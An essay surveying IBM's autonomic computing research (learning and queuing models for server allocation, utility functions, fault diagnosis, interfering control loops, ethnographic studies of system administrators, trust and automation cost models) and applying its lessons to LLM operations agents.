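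The learner did about as well as the queuing model, which was impressive for software with so little built-in knowledge but gave companies little reason to switch. Training was also slow. In *Autonomic Computing Research Challenges*, Kephart (2005) reported a run that began from random values and needed about 25,000 updates, or 16 hours. A business cannot serve its customers with an untrained system for that long, so an autonomic system has to work acceptably from the start.

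The hybrid method of 2006 avoided this. A queuing model ran the data centre while the researchers recorded its decisions and the results. They then trained a small neural network on the recording, away from the live system, and used the trained network to allocate servers. Its inputs were current demand, the previous number of servers and the proposed new number. The test used eight servers, two trading sites and a batch job, with a new allocation every five seconds.

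The network earned 10.0 percent more than the best queuing model when requests arrived independently, and 11.9 percent more when a fixed group of simulated customers waited for each reply before sending the next request. The researchers then made every reassigned server unavailable for 4.5 seconds, and the gains rose to 16.4 and 27.9 percent. Much of the largest gain came from preventing the arbiter from repeatedly reassigning servers. Under heavy load, one trading site's manager requested seven servers while the other's estimate varied between one and two. The arbiter therefore kept switching between allocations of 7, 1 and 0 servers and of 1, 2 and 5, and the servers being moved were unavailable each time. The network had learned that moving servers reduced earnings, and it kept the busy site at five servers.

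This was probably the best result the field got from machine learning, but Tesauro and colleagues noted that the software had to be retrained whenever the hardware or the service contract changed, and that the system went back to using the queuing model while the software gathered new data. The method suited decisions that recur often and quickly produce a numerical reward, such as how to divide up servers, but not the repair of a fault that has never occurred before. In 2006 the team was still investigating whether a commercial version was feasible.

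A feedback controller, like the one that tuned the Apache web server, can work with a rough model because it keeps measuring the result and correcting its errors. IBM's researchers also put one in a server's firmware, where it continuously adjusted the processor's speed to keep power use under a cap. Tesauro, Das and colleagues (2007), in *Managing Power Consumption and Performance of Computing Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, trained a hybrid learner to choose the cap, and saved more than 10 percent of the server's power while response times stayed close to the target. Feedback control is very good at holding a measurable quantity at a given value, but, as with Apache, something else has to choose the value and fix any fault that the controller can't correct by adjusting its settings.

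Large products had hundreds of settings, but Kephart (2005), in *Research Challenges of Autonomic Computing*, noted that a learning algorithm could handle perhaps one or two dozen in a reasonable time. Someone had to identify the ones that mattered in a given situation. A language model that has read the manuals might do this well, and it could also write a queuing model and fit it to the data, which would save a lot of expert labour. The measurements would still be necessary, because a plausible guess at the service rate μ is of little use when a server is near the limit of its capacity.

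### Finding out what people want

In his 2011 talk, Kephart gave an example of how easily a utility function can go wrong. An administrator wants to save energy on cooling, provided that none of ten temperature sensors goes above a limit. The obvious formula multiplies the value of the energy saved by 1 for each sensor below the limit and by 0 for each sensor above it. The result is zero whether one sensor is too hot or all ten are, so the software would treat both cases as equally bad, although most administrators would much prefer one hot sensor to ten.

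The remedy was to replace the sudden drop from 1 to 0 with a smooth curve:

U(T) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(Tmax − T)))

With α set to 2, a sensor one degree over the limit scores about 0.12. One such sensor among nine cool ones gives a product of about 0.12, while ten of them give less than a billionth, so the formula now ranks the two states correctly. Finding the earlier error, however, required someone to think of comparing those states. The choice of function also mattered when IBM's researchers tested three utility functions for trading off power against speed. Kephart reported that the results depended significantly on the function used, with power savings of up to 65 percent without a breach of the service agreement.

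One response was to ask for less information. In *Cooperative Negotiation in Autonomic Systems using Incremental Utility Elicitation*, Boutilier, Das and colleagues had the arbiter request a few utility values at a time instead of a complete utility function from every application. The arbiter then chose the allocation that could fall short of the best one by the smallest amount in the worst case, a rule called minimax regret.

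In the toy example, suppose the arbiter knows only that two servers are worth between 60 and 75 to B, and three are worth between 100 and 110. Giving each application two servers could fall short of the best choice by as much as 20, while giving A one and B three could fall short by at most 5. The arbiter therefore gives A one and B three, which is in fact the best split. In preliminary experiments, Boutilier and colleagues found near-optimal allocations by this standard from a small number of sampled values, and Patrascu, Boutilier and colleagues later developed a much faster algorithm. These methods can work with vague answers, but they can't correct wrong ones.

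Ordinary policies also caused trouble. Kephart's 2005 survey of research challenges gives the example of a rule to update the operating system every four months. The rule is harder to program than it sounds, because the update may conflict with other software or the server may be too busy to restart. People who write such a rule expect whoever follows it to use judgment in these cases.

An LLM agent can take the rule as written and has some idea of the exceptions. It could also interview an owner, draft the utility function and test awkward cases, such as one hot sensor against ten, before deployment. The main concern is whether it asks when an instruction is unclear or makes its own assumption.

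### Diagnosing a fault nobody foresaw

The four-step method does not cover faults that the system's designers did not anticipate. S(C; O) describes how the system behaves in the conditions they considered, and such faults are in neither the controls nor the observations, so diagnosis needed separate mechanisms.

Kephart's survey gives the example of a customer whose session with a website suddenly fails. The cause could be the customer's own computer, the network, or any of a large number of servers and routers at the other end. Most diagnostic software of the time applied rules to streams of events, and experts had to write those rules, potentially a great many.

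A more efficient technique was to send test requests, called probes, along overlapping routes. If a probe through components X and Y fails and another through Y and Z succeeds, X is probably at fault, assuming only one component is broken. IBM's researchers had methods for choosing the smallest useful set of probes and were trying to extend them to larger systems and several simultaneous failures. But the technique depends on an accurate map of which components rely on which, and in a working data centre those dependencies keep changing.

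Kephart pointed out that a rough diagnosis is often good enough. If the system can identify the faulty server, it can replace it before anyone finds the cause, much as Unity replaced a failed policy repository. This works when a machine has crashed, but not when the replacement has the same fault, for example because it loads the same incorrect setting.

Diagnosis is where a language model might change the most. It can read unfamiliar logs and suggest causes that nobody listed in advance. It can also produce a convincing but false explanation, so its diagnoses need to be tested on a benchmark of faults with known causes, which autonomic computing lacked.

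### Planning a repair

Kephart thought automated repair was perhaps the hardest stage. The straightforward approach was a database that paired known symptoms with remedies, but filling it was laborious, and it could not help with new problems.

Armando Fox and colleagues tried to reduce the need for accurate diagnosis. They designed software in small pieces that could each restart separately, so that "micro-rebooting" a faulty piece took tenths of a second, compared with ten seconds to several minutes for a whole application. A mistaken restart then causes little disruption, although too many false alarms will still slow the system down. Restarting does not fix broken hardware, a bad configuration or corrupted stored data.

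Michael Littman and colleagues injected faults into a network and used reinforcement learning to find sequences of tests and repairs that fixed them, without ever identifying the faults. Kephart questioned whether this approach would scale, because a larger system has many more possible faults and repairs.

The most general approach was automated planning, in which software assembles a sequence of actions to get from the current state to the desired one. A planner needs a description of what must be true before each action and what will be true afterwards. In a real data centre those descriptions are incomplete, and conditions may change while the plan runs, so Kephart wanted planners that could work despite the gaps, check their progress and replan when something went wrong.

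An LLM agent already works much like that, one step at a time, and it can write a repair that isn't in any catalogue. But it doesn't have a complete description of what each action will do either. A conventional planner with a gap in its knowledge may find no plan, which is at least safe. A language model will usually produce a command anyway, and on a live system the wrong command can make the incident worse.

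### Keeping control loops from disturbing one another

Managers can interfere with each other even if each has a good model, a clear goal and sound repairs. *Autonomic Multi-Agent Management of Power and Performance in Data Centers* (Das, Kephart and colleagues, 2008) gives a simple case. A company keeps some spare servers idle to guard against failures. A power manager would switch them off and a performance manager would put them to work, and each would be right given its own goal.

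Conflicting goals aren't even necessary. Suppose a controller watches response time and, in each round, makes a correction equal to g times the current error. The error then changes as follows:

e(k+1) = (1 − g)·e(k)

This settles if g is between 0 and 2. With g = 1.2 and a starting error of 100 milliseconds, the error goes to −20, then 4, and soon disappears. Now add a second, identical controller that acts on the same error without taking account of the first. Together they correct twice as much, so the factor becomes 1 − 2g, and the error goes from 100 to −140 to 196 and keeps growing. Two controllers that are stable separately have made the system unstable together. (These numbers are invented too, but the effect is standard control theory.)

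IBM's researchers met a similar problem in the 2007 power experiment. They had to limit their power manager to one change in processor speed every 30 seconds, because more frequent changes disrupted the commercial product that managed performance. The product's internal models were based on a constant processor speed.

The usual proofs that a reinforcement learner will settle on good choices assume that its environment stays the same, but when two learners adapt at once, each keeps changing the other's environment. In the 2005 experiments, two learning application managers appeared to settle, though Tesauro and colleagues noted that the standard proofs did not cover their case. In slides from that year, Kephart listed a theory of interacting feedback loops among the things the field still had to develop, and asked whether there are fundamental limits on controlling the behaviour that emerges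 from them.

Without a general theory, researchers built coordinators for particular cases. In *Coordinating multiple autonomic managers to achieve specified power-performance tradeoffs* (2007), Kephart, Chan and colleagues used a single utility function to set objectives for both power and performance in a small system that processed web transactions. Das and colleagues put a coordinating agent between a power manager and a performance manager on four servers. Under typical daily and weekly patterns of demand, they cut power use by more than 25 percent by switching off servers when demand was low, without incurring penalties under the service agreement. They rejected a single central controller, which might have been simpler, because companies buy separate products to manage performance, power and availability.

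Coordination also requires some knowledge of what each manager is doing. Kansal, Liu and colleagues (2009) warned in *Semantic-less Coordination of Power Management and Application Performance* that uncoordinated power controls could cause unsafe behaviour, and that designers often could not see into all the modules they needed to coordinate, such as applications in the cloud.

IBM had this difficulty with its own products. *Achieving Self-Management via Utility Functions* (Kephart and Das, 2007) describes putting Unity's approach into Tivoli Intelligent Orchestrator, which allocated servers, and WebSphere Extended Deployment, which ran applications on them. In the clean design, Orchestrator would query WebSphere for the value of having a given number of servers. But the existing Orchestrator used the likelihood of missing a response-time goal, while WebSphere expressed its needs in processor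 cycles per second. The two products also had different release schedules, so IBM had to introduce the change in stages. Since two products from one company needed this much work, it is hard to be optimistic about agreement between competitors.

The problem of coordinating autonomic managers persisted after IBM's programme ended. In *Component-Based Autonomic Managers for Coordination Control*, Gueye, de Palma and Rutten describe a field with many managers that each handle a single concern, but no settled way to coordinate them. In October 2025, two automated processes interfered with each other and set off a major outage of Amazon's DynamoDB database.

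Kephart had hoped that utility functions would become a common language for managers from different suppliers. LLM agents might be able to use ordinary English instead. One agent could announce that it was about to switch off four servers, and another could object. An agent could also read the logs of two older tools and notice that they were undoing each other's work. But an LLM agent that changes settings adds another control loop, which is slower and less regular than the controllers beneath it. An engineer needs to know g to tell whether the two controllers in the example would settle, and nobody can provide a value of g for an LLM agent.

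## Field studies of operators: why they withheld trust

Unlike a laboratory prototype, a product in a data centre has to satisfy operators who can switch it off. IBM's DB2 developers found that some customers would not buy an automatic feature without an off switch. By then, a group at IBM's Almaden laboratory had spent several years watching operators at work, and what they saw explains much of that caution.

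### Nearly 200 hours of video

In *Usable Autonomic Computing Systems* (2004), Barrett, Maglio and colleagues described following database and web administrators at large American centres that ran computer systems for customers. Two researchers made each visit, which lasted three to five days, and usually shadowed one administrator a day. One took notes and occasionally asked questions while the other filmed. They collected nearly 200 hours of video. The group eventually made 16 visits, to six sites according to most of its accounts and seven according to Eben Haber's 2010 talk.

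The method gives a lot of detail about very few people. Haber and Kandogan, in *Security Administration in the Wild*, admitted that they could not easily tell how representative their subjects were. Some companies and government offices refused to let them watch or film, and more than once their hosts told them they should have come the week before. But the video was sometimes more accurate than the subjects' memory of how they had spent their time, which is a reason not to rely on surveys alone. The larger limitation is that the researchers watched people running conventional systems, since there were no autonomic ones to watch. The studies therefore give only indirect evidence of how operators would treat a system that managed itself.

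Many operators wrote scripts to automate their daily routines. One database administrator's scripts collected data from a large number of databases, produced status pages and raised alarms. But operators were suspicious of software whose display might not match the state of the machine. One told Barrett and colleagues that typed commands seemed "the most truthful and accurate for administration", while graphical tools had bugs and updated less often. Operators also knew what their own scripts would do, and could hardly know this as well for IBM's autonomic managers.

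### The missing semicolon

Administrators could change a production system only during short maintenance windows and had to avoid any data loss, so they rehearsed their changes. They might spend a week preparing to run a handful of commands. They typically tried a change on several sets of servers first, from a sandbox with no data to a staging server that exactly copied the production machine.

Christine, a database administrator, had to move some tables to a new file system, which she had never done before. (The researchers changed the names.) Her colleague Mike had notes and scripts from the last time he did it, and he sat beside her and checked each command. For every new test server, they edited the scripts by hand to change the server names. In the last rehearsal, they accidentally deleted a semicolon while editing. They stopped the script when errors appeared, but some of its commands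 had already run. They believed the script had created a faulty table, and they tried to delete the table. It didn't exist, so the database returned error messages, but they thought they had mistyped the delete command. They looked up the documentation and tried many other commands before realizing there was no table to delete. Getting the system back to its starting point took over an hour.

Rehearsal confined this mistake to a test machine. The incident also shows how a small slip grows when people misunderstand what the system has done. Barrett and colleagues concluded that autonomic systems would need more rehearsal than conventional ones, with realistic test copies, quick ways to undo a change, and a warning whenever a command could not be undone. They also suggested a gradual handover starting with recommendations, as in IBM's maturity levels.

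Even careful rehearsal can miss faults that appear in production. In *Collaboration in System Administration*, Haber and two colleagues followed an intermittent web application failure that a dedicated team could not reproduce on any test system. Detailed logging made the application too slow to use at the load that triggered the fault. Eight to ten specialists met in one room, others joined by telephone, and the team needed more than 80 days to find the cause. Autonomic managers and LLM agents are even harder to test because they choose their actions according to conditions at the time. An agent that performs well on a staging server may act differently in production, so a successful rehearsal is weaker evidence about an agent than about a fixed script.

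### Knowing what the system is doing

Barrett and colleagues borrowed three questions from research on airline cockpits: what is the system doing, why is it doing that, and what will it do next? An operator with good "situation awareness" can answer all three, but the administrators often could not. In one case a firewall setting blocked communication between two servers, and the researchers thought a simple drawing of the configuration would have saved hours. In a case they took from another researcher, an operator reformatted a backup disk, believing there was a second backup. The second had failed long before, and the main database crashed during the reformatting.

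Interruptions made the administrators' work harder. In three troubleshooting episodes, they spent about a quarter of their time on obstacles outside the original problem, such as finding the person who controlled access to a server and persuading her to grant it. They also did several jobs at once. Christine once chose the command for an offline backup, which stops the database, when she needed the one for an online backup, which leaves it running. The two commands were in a prepared list and differed by one character. According to Haber in *System Administrators in the Wild!*, she was probably thinking about both backups, because the offline one was due the next day. She had time to correct the mistake because she had scheduled the command instead of running it at once.

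### George's port number

The group's best-known case is that of George, a web administrator with three years' experience. He had to set up a new web server outside a company's firewall and connect it to an authentication server inside, so that customers could reach their e-mail. By Friday morning he had a few minutes' work left. Then he got an error message with little information beyond the fact that a connection had failed, and he spent over two hours looking for the cause.

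George had to enter an "internal port", which the instructions did not define. He thought this meant the port his new web server would use to contact the authentication server, and entered 7137. The setting was actually for traffic in the opposite direction, from the authentication server back to the web server, and the firewall blocked 7137. Every web server there contacted the authentication server on port 7135, which the firewall allowed. The software tested only that connection, so the mistake did not show up until later.

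The architect of the application helped George by telephone, and technical support and one of the software's developers joined by instant message. None of them had access to the system, so they could only ask George what he saw and tell him what to type. George misread the results of a network trace and passed on his misreading, which deprived them of an important clue. In his talk, Haber describes George looking straight at the cause and dismissing it. The researchers coded the session in half-minute slices and found that George was dealing with other people in 91 percent of them and with the system in 6 percent.

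A colleague, Ted, found the fault after he returned to his own office and examined the machine himself. He then had to convince George. Typed orders didn't persuade him, and they made progress only when they moved to the telephone and Ted began to explain which way the traffic was going.

An LLM agent that investigates an incident and reports in prose is in much the same position as George. The operator relies on the agent's interpretation of the system, so even an expert will be misled by its mistakes unless someone can check the machine independently.

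### What automation could make worse

From these observations and earlier research on automation, Barrett and colleagues predicted that autonomic computing could make an operator's job harder in several ways. Operators could make mistakes in setting high-level policies, just as they do in typing commands, but the system could also misinterpret a policy and carry out the wrong goal flawlessly. Like Kephart and Chess, the researchers expected each mistake to spread further than before. They also expected operators to become less vigilant as they came to rely on the system. Operators' workload would fall in normal times but rise in emergencies, when they would have to step into a complex system in an unexpected state.

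Much of this goes back to *Ironies of Automation* (1983), in which the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge drew on chemical plants, power stations and aircraft to argue that automation can enlarge the problems it is supposed to remove. Designers automate tasks because they consider the human operator unreliable, but they leave the operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate. These include the hardest ones, and the operator now gets less practice at them.

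Bainbridge explained that manual skill fades without use, so an experienced operator who has spent years watching a machine may take over like a beginner. Knowledge of how the process behaves fades too, and people who never ran it by hand may not acquire it at all. An operator also needs a working picture of the current state, which takes time to build. In some plants, operators came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but in an emergency there is no time for that. She also noted that automatic control can hide a developing fault by compensating for it until it is too large to control.

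Supervising the machine is no easier. Experiments on vigilance had shown that even highly motivated people can watch a source of information for only about half an hour when little happens on it. If a computer makes decisions faster than a person and weighs more factors, the person can't check each decision, only judge whether the results look acceptable. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". At one plant, managers had to be present at night because the operators otherwise switched the process to manual. She concluded that the most successful systems, which rarely need intervention, may need the most spending on training. Decades later, Strauch judged in *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years* that the problems she described remained.

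The half-hour limit on attention matters less in data centres than in control rooms, because Barrett and colleagues rarely saw administrators watching a console for trouble. The administrators mostly reacted to failures, and some had already programmed alarms to page them. The problem of taking over still applies fully. An operator paged at night starts without a working picture of the system, and has more to catch up on if software has been changing its configuration all week.

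### Assistants in a simulated city

IBM's researchers also tried to measure trust directly, using a computer game called Policity in which players run a city. *Policity* (Campbell, Kandogan and colleagues, 2005) reports the first experiment, in which participants managed the city either by hand or by setting policies for the software to carry out. Novices performed 50 percent better with policies, although their workload from the interface was significantly higher. This supported IBM's basic idea, at least for beginners and in a game.

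The second experiment, by Kenya Freeman Oduor and Christopher Campbell of IBM, gave students expert "assistants" inside the game. Some students got reliable assistants, and others got ones that sometimes gave poor advice. Couch and Chiarini (2007) report in *CHIMIT '07*, their summary of the conference where IBM presented the work, that players eventually ignored the unreliable assistants and, to a lesser degree, the reliable ones. One conclusion was that reliability alone does not earn trust, and that an automatic manager should also reveal its past accuracy or some of the logic behind its decisions.

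The result supports the first half of that conclusion better than the second. According to the summary, the experiment varied how reliable the assistants were but not how much they explained, so it doesn't show whether explanations would have helped. Students may simply have preferred to play the game themselves.

It is also hard to know whether professionals would use the assistant more or less than the students did. Operators have more reason to be cautious, because following bad advice can take down a customer's business, while the students had only points to lose. But operators also have months to observe a tool and much more tedious work they would like to hand over. The game does show that people can leave a good assistant unused even when nothing serious is at stake.

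### When is a self-managing system predictable?

*Can self-managed systems be trusted?* (McCann, de Lemos and colleagues, 2006) starts from the system instead of the operator. One of its definitions bases trust on predictability, meaning that one can always infer what a system will do under known conditions. Designers can achieve this when they can describe the process completely. The paper's example is a component that runs two parallel channels of data and stops as soon as they disagree. Assuming only one channel ever fails at a time, the component never produces a wrong output, and anyone relying on it can examine that assumption.

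Other systems learn from data, for example to recognize new kinds of anomaly as their environment changes. Because they learn, they can cope with events nobody foresaw, but nobody can fully predict their behaviour. McCann and colleagues saw this as a trade-off between adaptability and predictability, and suggested safety margins to keep a system's behaviour within bounds. They also thought that trust in a learning system would not transfer easily between machines. Even if a detector works on the machine that created it, an expert should validate it before other machines use it. They expected that suppliers could at first give safe assurances only within closed groups of organizations or technologies. IBM, by contrast, had hoped for autonomic managers that negotiated across company boundaries.

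Their paper also offers a way to measure trust. A component's trust level is the probability that it delivers the accuracy it advertises. The software starts by treating every level from 0 to 1 as equally likely, then updates its estimate with each report of success or failure. It uses only recent reports, because a component can get better or worse.

In the simplest textbook version of this calculation, *s* successes in *n* trials give an estimate of (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Nine successes in ten give 0.83, and 90 in 100 give 0.89 with much more certainty. An operator would need about 300 successes without a failure to be 95 percent sure that a component succeeds more than 99 percent of the time. A tool that adjusts memory 60 times an hour could reach that number in five hours, but one that repairs major incidents might take years, and by then its supplier would probably have replaced the model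 inside it.

### Three things people call trust

"Trust" in these studies covers at least three things, and Ted needed all of them to persuade George. George knew him as a competent colleague, which was evidence of reliability. Ted explained which way the traffic went, so that George could understand the reason for the change. He also told George, "If it doesn't work, you can beat me up after," which was both a joke and an offer of accountability.

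Reliability, transparency and protection from blame can partly substitute for one another. Haber argued in his talk that people will work with a "black box" only if it is completely reliable or at least partly transparent. Few car owners understand their gearbox, but it nearly always works and the manufacturer is liable if it doesn't. Operators in 2004 had good reason to be cautious about an autonomic manager, because it had no long record, its reasons were hard to see, and whoever switched it on would probably take the blame.

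Kaminski, Agrawal and colleagues (2005), in *&lt;username&gt;, I Need You!*, compared an autonomic system with a subordinate who has standing orders and a lot of freedom in carrying them out. They thought transparency and accountability were necessary for trust but not enough. They wrote that trust ultimately depends on whether subordinates know their own limits and ask for help when they reach them. In their proposed design, which they had not yet built, the system would decide whether to ask by weighing how closely a problem resembled earlier ones, how urgent it was, whether the action was reversible and how recently it had bothered the same people.

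An LLM agent can write an explanation for everything it does, in a more readable form than any autonomic manager of the time could. This mainly helps operators understand the agent. It doesn't give the agent a track record, and a wrong diagnosis can come with a very good explanation. An agent also can't be accountable in the way an employee or supplier can, since it has no job or money to lose, though a written record does make it easier to establish afterwards which person approved what. *Human-in-the-Loop Runbook Improvement with Agentic Support Automation* (2026) describes agents that gather information and follow written procedures for engineers. It leaves the decisions to people because "humans will inevitably be held accountable".

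### Are agents' explanations accurate?

An explanation could misstate what happened in the system, or it could describe reasoning that did not produce the agent's answer. Researchers who work on incident diagnosis have mostly studied the first kind of error.

*Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (Riddell, Riddell et al., 2026) ran six openly available models through 48,000 simulated diagnoses. The models received alerts and a map of the system's dependencies, and had to name the faulty component, the type of fault and the path by which it spread. Those working as agents also had to justify every use of a tool. The researchers used another language model to sort the errors in the written reasoning into 16 types. Some types predicted whether the final diagnosis would be correct, so it is worth checking the reasoning for them.

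But a correct diagnosis doesn't guarantee a sound explanation. *Cloud-OpsBench* (2026) examines three cases in which an agent named the right component and the right cause without collecting the essential evidence. In one, the cause was a mismatch between two labels, which the agent never directly checked. The paper also describes an error that George would have recognized, in which an agent tests a connection on the wrong port, gets a genuine failure, and treats it as a symptom of the incident.

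*CloudIR-Bench* (2026) tested models on written incident reports and found that the models fabricated plausible causes and left out critical technical details. In one case, a model correctly identified file uploads as the affected feature but attributed the failure to a generic "backend service, API, or database" problem, when the cause was a configuration change in a load balancer. Incident reports contain much less evidence than a live system, so an agent with tools would probably do better.

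### Do explanations improve people's judgment?

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested how explanations affect readers who can't check the answer themselves. They recruited high school graduates, 25 in each of five groups, to judge a model's answers to difficult exam problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. Each participant saw four right answers and four wrong ones, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgment. The shares of wrong answers accepted can be calculated from the paper's accuracy figures.

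| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% |
| The model's full reasoning | 76% | 55% |
| A summary of that reasoning | 65% | 52% |
| An argument that the answer is right | 75% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

Palod and colleagues concluded that full reasoning and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them. That is somewhat too strong, because both raised acceptance of right answers much more than of wrong ones. Each figure for wrong answers also rests on only about 100 judgments, so gaps of a few points could be chance. More worryingly, people accepted nearly half of the wrong answers even when they saw arguments on both sides. These participants had good reason to be suspicious, since half the answers were wrong. By Bainbridge's reasoning, an operator whose agent is nearly always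 right would check less carefully.

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that explanations made people rely more on a model's answers, including incorrect ones, and that visible inconsistencies in an explanation could reduce this overreliance. A more fluent model may explain a wrong answer without such inconsistencies. *LLM4Trust* (2026) reported a more favourable result. Its 20 volunteers answered 12 questions with and without a model's explanations, which raised their accuracy by 29 percent and their confidence by 25 percent. If the model was usually right, accuracy could rise overall even if the volunteers also followed it when it was wrong.

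None of these participants was an operator handling an incident. Operators can often check an answer, which the exam experiment deliberately prevented. The most useful evidence about them comes from a deployed tool. According to *Log-Insight* (2026), engineers at first hesitated to act on the tool's generated summaries during serious outages, so its developers attached the evidence to every report. For example, one entry showed that a particular server address appeared in 15.3 percent of the error logs and in none of the logs of successful requests. The tool copies such figures unchanged from an earlier step of the analysis instead of having the language model write them, and engineers can confirm them by querying the logs. Engineers said that being able to verify individual clues was the key to using the tool, and that they looked at the evidence even when they trusted the overall conclusion.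 *JustDiag!* (2026) applies a similar idea by showing alternative diagnoses and the remaining uncertainty beside the evidence, but still warns that too much trust could spread a wrong diagnosis.

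## Cost studies: when automation cost more than it saved

Operators can lose time by using an automatic tool even when they trust it completely, because someone has to prepare it, maintain it and clean up after its failures. At the height of the autonomic computing campaign, the IBM researchers Brown and Hellerstein argued in *Reducing the Cost of IT Operations* (2005) that automation does not necessarily make operations cheaper, which they called a "heretical position". They were not opponents of automation, since Hellerstein had helped build the Apache controller. Their evidence came from several working data centres and concerned software distribution, the routine job of installing programs on servers.

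### The work that automation added

To install a program by hand, an administrator obtained the software, then on every server checked that the machine met the requirements, configured and ran the installer, verified the result and fixed any problems. Distribution software took over most of the repeated steps, so the administrator normally only had to choose a package and start it.

But the distribution software needed each install as a package containing the files and an exact procedure. The data centres therefore needed a packager, who worked out which settings differed between servers, wrote the procedure, tested it and ran a pilot install. They also needed someone to maintain the distribution system. Whenever that system changed, staff had to find and rewrite the packages affected.

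Failures also became harder to deal with. The cause could now be the package, the server or the distribution system, and a bad package might already have reached many machines. Brown, Hellerstein and Keller (2006), in *Automating System Administration*, added that recovery often took more skill than the manual work that had been automated, because it required a deep understanding of the automation. A company where nobody had this skill was at risk whenever the automation failed.

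In the data centres' records, 19 percent of requested installs failed. At least 7 percent of requested installs failed because of the way the distribution system was set up, a problem that manual installation doesn't have. The automation therefore caused more than a third of the failures. But Brown and Hellerstein give no failure rate for manual installs, so their data don't show that people would have done better overall.

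### The break-even point

All this preparation pays only if a package gets enough use, and 25 percent of the packages went to fewer than 15 servers before they became obsolete. To find out how much use is enough, let F be the extra hours needed to prepare the automation, m the hours per manual install, a the hours of human work per automated install, and N the number of installs. Both methods share some setup work, S. The totals are:

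Manual: S + N·m

Automated: S + F + N·a

Automation is cheaper when F + N·a is less than N·m, which gives the break-even condition:

N > F / (m − a)

Suppose a package takes 100 hours to prepare, a manual install takes 15 hours, and an automated one still takes 3 hours of someone's time, mostly for recovering from errors. Each automated install saves 12 hours. Dividing 100 by 12 gives 8.3, so automation saves time overall once there are at least nine servers.

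These values fall within the ranges Brown and Hellerstein gave for complex packages. Preparation could exceed 100 hours, while a manual install took 10 to 20 hours and an automated one took 1 to 5. Their break-even range of about 5 to 20 servers comes from dividing 100 hours of preparation by the most and least time automation could save per install, which is 19 hours (20 − 1) and 5 hours (10 − 5). They described the hours per install as their intuition after reviewing IBM's data, so the range is rough.

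By the same formula, reducing preparation would have helped most. Halving it would have lowered the break-even point for the package in the example to five servers, while eliminating all human work from the automated installs would have lowered it only to seven.

Brown and Hellerstein concluded that the data centres should not have automated 15 to 30 percent of their installs. That figure is probably too high. They read it off a chart that counts packages rather than installs, so a package installed on 300 servers counts only once. Rarely used packages must have made up a much smaller share of installs than of packages. They also applied the threshold for complex packages to simple ones. Elsewhere in the paper they say only that these installs "may have been less costly" by hand.

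The data centres went ahead with the automation anyway. Brown and colleagues explain that the benefit on the other 70 to 85 percent outweighed the loss. Installing the rarely used packages by hand would have been cheaper still, but this requires knowing in advance how many servers will need a package.

One remedy was to make servers more alike, so that each package could reach more of them. Brown and Hellerstein warned that a faulty package would then do more damage, and that departments might resist, since many had abandoned mainframes in the late 1980s to gain more control over their own computing.

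### Failures that arrive all at once

The break-even formula treats every hour of work as equally costly, whenever it falls. Couch, Wu and Susanto (2005), in *Toward a Cost Model for System Administration*, argued that for a support team with a fixed budget, the cost that varies most is the time other people spend waiting for help. They modelled the team as a queue, in which delays grow steeply near the limit of capacity, as they did for the servers in IBM's queuing models. An administrator who can handle 10 requests a day and receives 9 takes a day on average to complete each one. At 9.5 requests a day, it takes two days. (The numbers are invented.)

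Couch and colleagues thought many teams worked close to this limit. In a simulation, they gave a nearly overloaded team 100 extra requests in a short burst, and waiting times rose sharply. Spreading the same 100 requests over a longer period avoided most of the delay, except for an administrator working alone, who could not keep up either way. A mistake in automation tends to produce a burst of requests because it can break hundreds of machines at once, so Couch and colleagues recommended upgrading a few users at a time. The simulated administrators all worked at the same speed around the clock, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size.

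Couch and colleagues also complained that the cost case for autonomic computing often left out troubleshooting. The cost case for LLM agents could leave it out too. If an agent proposes changes faster than people can approve them, the proposals wait in the same queue as the operators' other work.

### The same formula for an LLM agent

An LLM agent can work from ordinary instructions, so it may need much less preparation than a software package. But someone may have to check its work every time. The table compares the options for the install in the earlier example. It uses hypothetical times for the agent, with 5 hours for setup and 4, 14 or 15 hours per server for checking, including any corrections.

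| Servers | By hand | Package | Agent, 4 hours' checking | Agent, 14 hours' checking | Agent, 15 hours' checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 103 | 9 | 19 | 20 |
| 5 | 75 | 115 | 25 | 75 | 80 |
| 6 | 90 | 118 | 29 | 89 | 95 |
| 9 | 135 | 127 | 41 | 131 | 140 |
| 100 | 1,500 | 400 | 405 | 1,405 | 1,505 |

*Total hours of human work, leaving out the setup that all methods share.*

If checking the agent's work takes 4 hours per server, the agent saves time from the first server. If checking takes 14 hours, it saves time only from the sixth. At 15 hours or more it never saves time, because checking takes at least as long as doing the job by hand.

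An agent that needs 4 hours of checking takes less work than the package until the 95th server, so it suits jobs too rare to justify a package, where conventional automation was weakest. If checking takes 14 hours, the agent is the option that takes the least work only for six to eight servers. It might be better to have the agent write the package and a person test it thoroughly once. If this cut the preparation from 100 hours to 20, the package would save work from the second server onward, and nobody would have to check an agent's work on each machine.

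An agent should therefore often be compared with a script rather than with manual work. *Separating Automation Gains from Agent Contributions in AI-Assisted Model Validation* (Ahmadi Achachlouei, 2026) makes this argument about banks, which have to check the models they use for credit decisions. An evaluation that compares an agent with manual practice can credit the agent with finding faults that ordinary automated tests already report. The paper also gives a break-even condition. The hours saved per use must exceed (C/N + c)/r, where C is the fixed cost, N the number of uses, c the running cost per use and r the cost of an hour of staff time. With $100,000 of fixed cost, $100 per use and staff at $150 an hour, the agent must save about 67 hours per use if the bank uses it 10 times, and 14 hours if it uses it 50 times. These figures are also assumed, and the paper doesn't test an agent,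 but they show how easily setup could exceed 5 hours in a regulated business.

### How long does checking take?

The best-known figures come from office work. *GDPval*, a 2025 benchmark from OpenAI, tests models on tasks from professionals' jobs. Its "naive" ratio for time saved divides the time a person needs by the time the model needs. Another ratio adds to the model's time the time an expert spends reviewing the result, plus the time to do the task by hand if the result isn't good enough.

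Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, points out that OpenAI announced a speedup of roughly 100 times, but that with review and rework GPT-5 made experts only 1.12 to 1.39 times faster. Review alone limited the speedup to 3.6 times, so checking took more than a quarter as long as doing the task. For a 15-hour install, the same proportion would mean about 4 hours of checking, which matches the favourable case in the table. The match is only weak support, because reading a finished document is different from checking a changed server. Models have improved a lot since GPT-5 and should need less rework, but someone still has to read the result.

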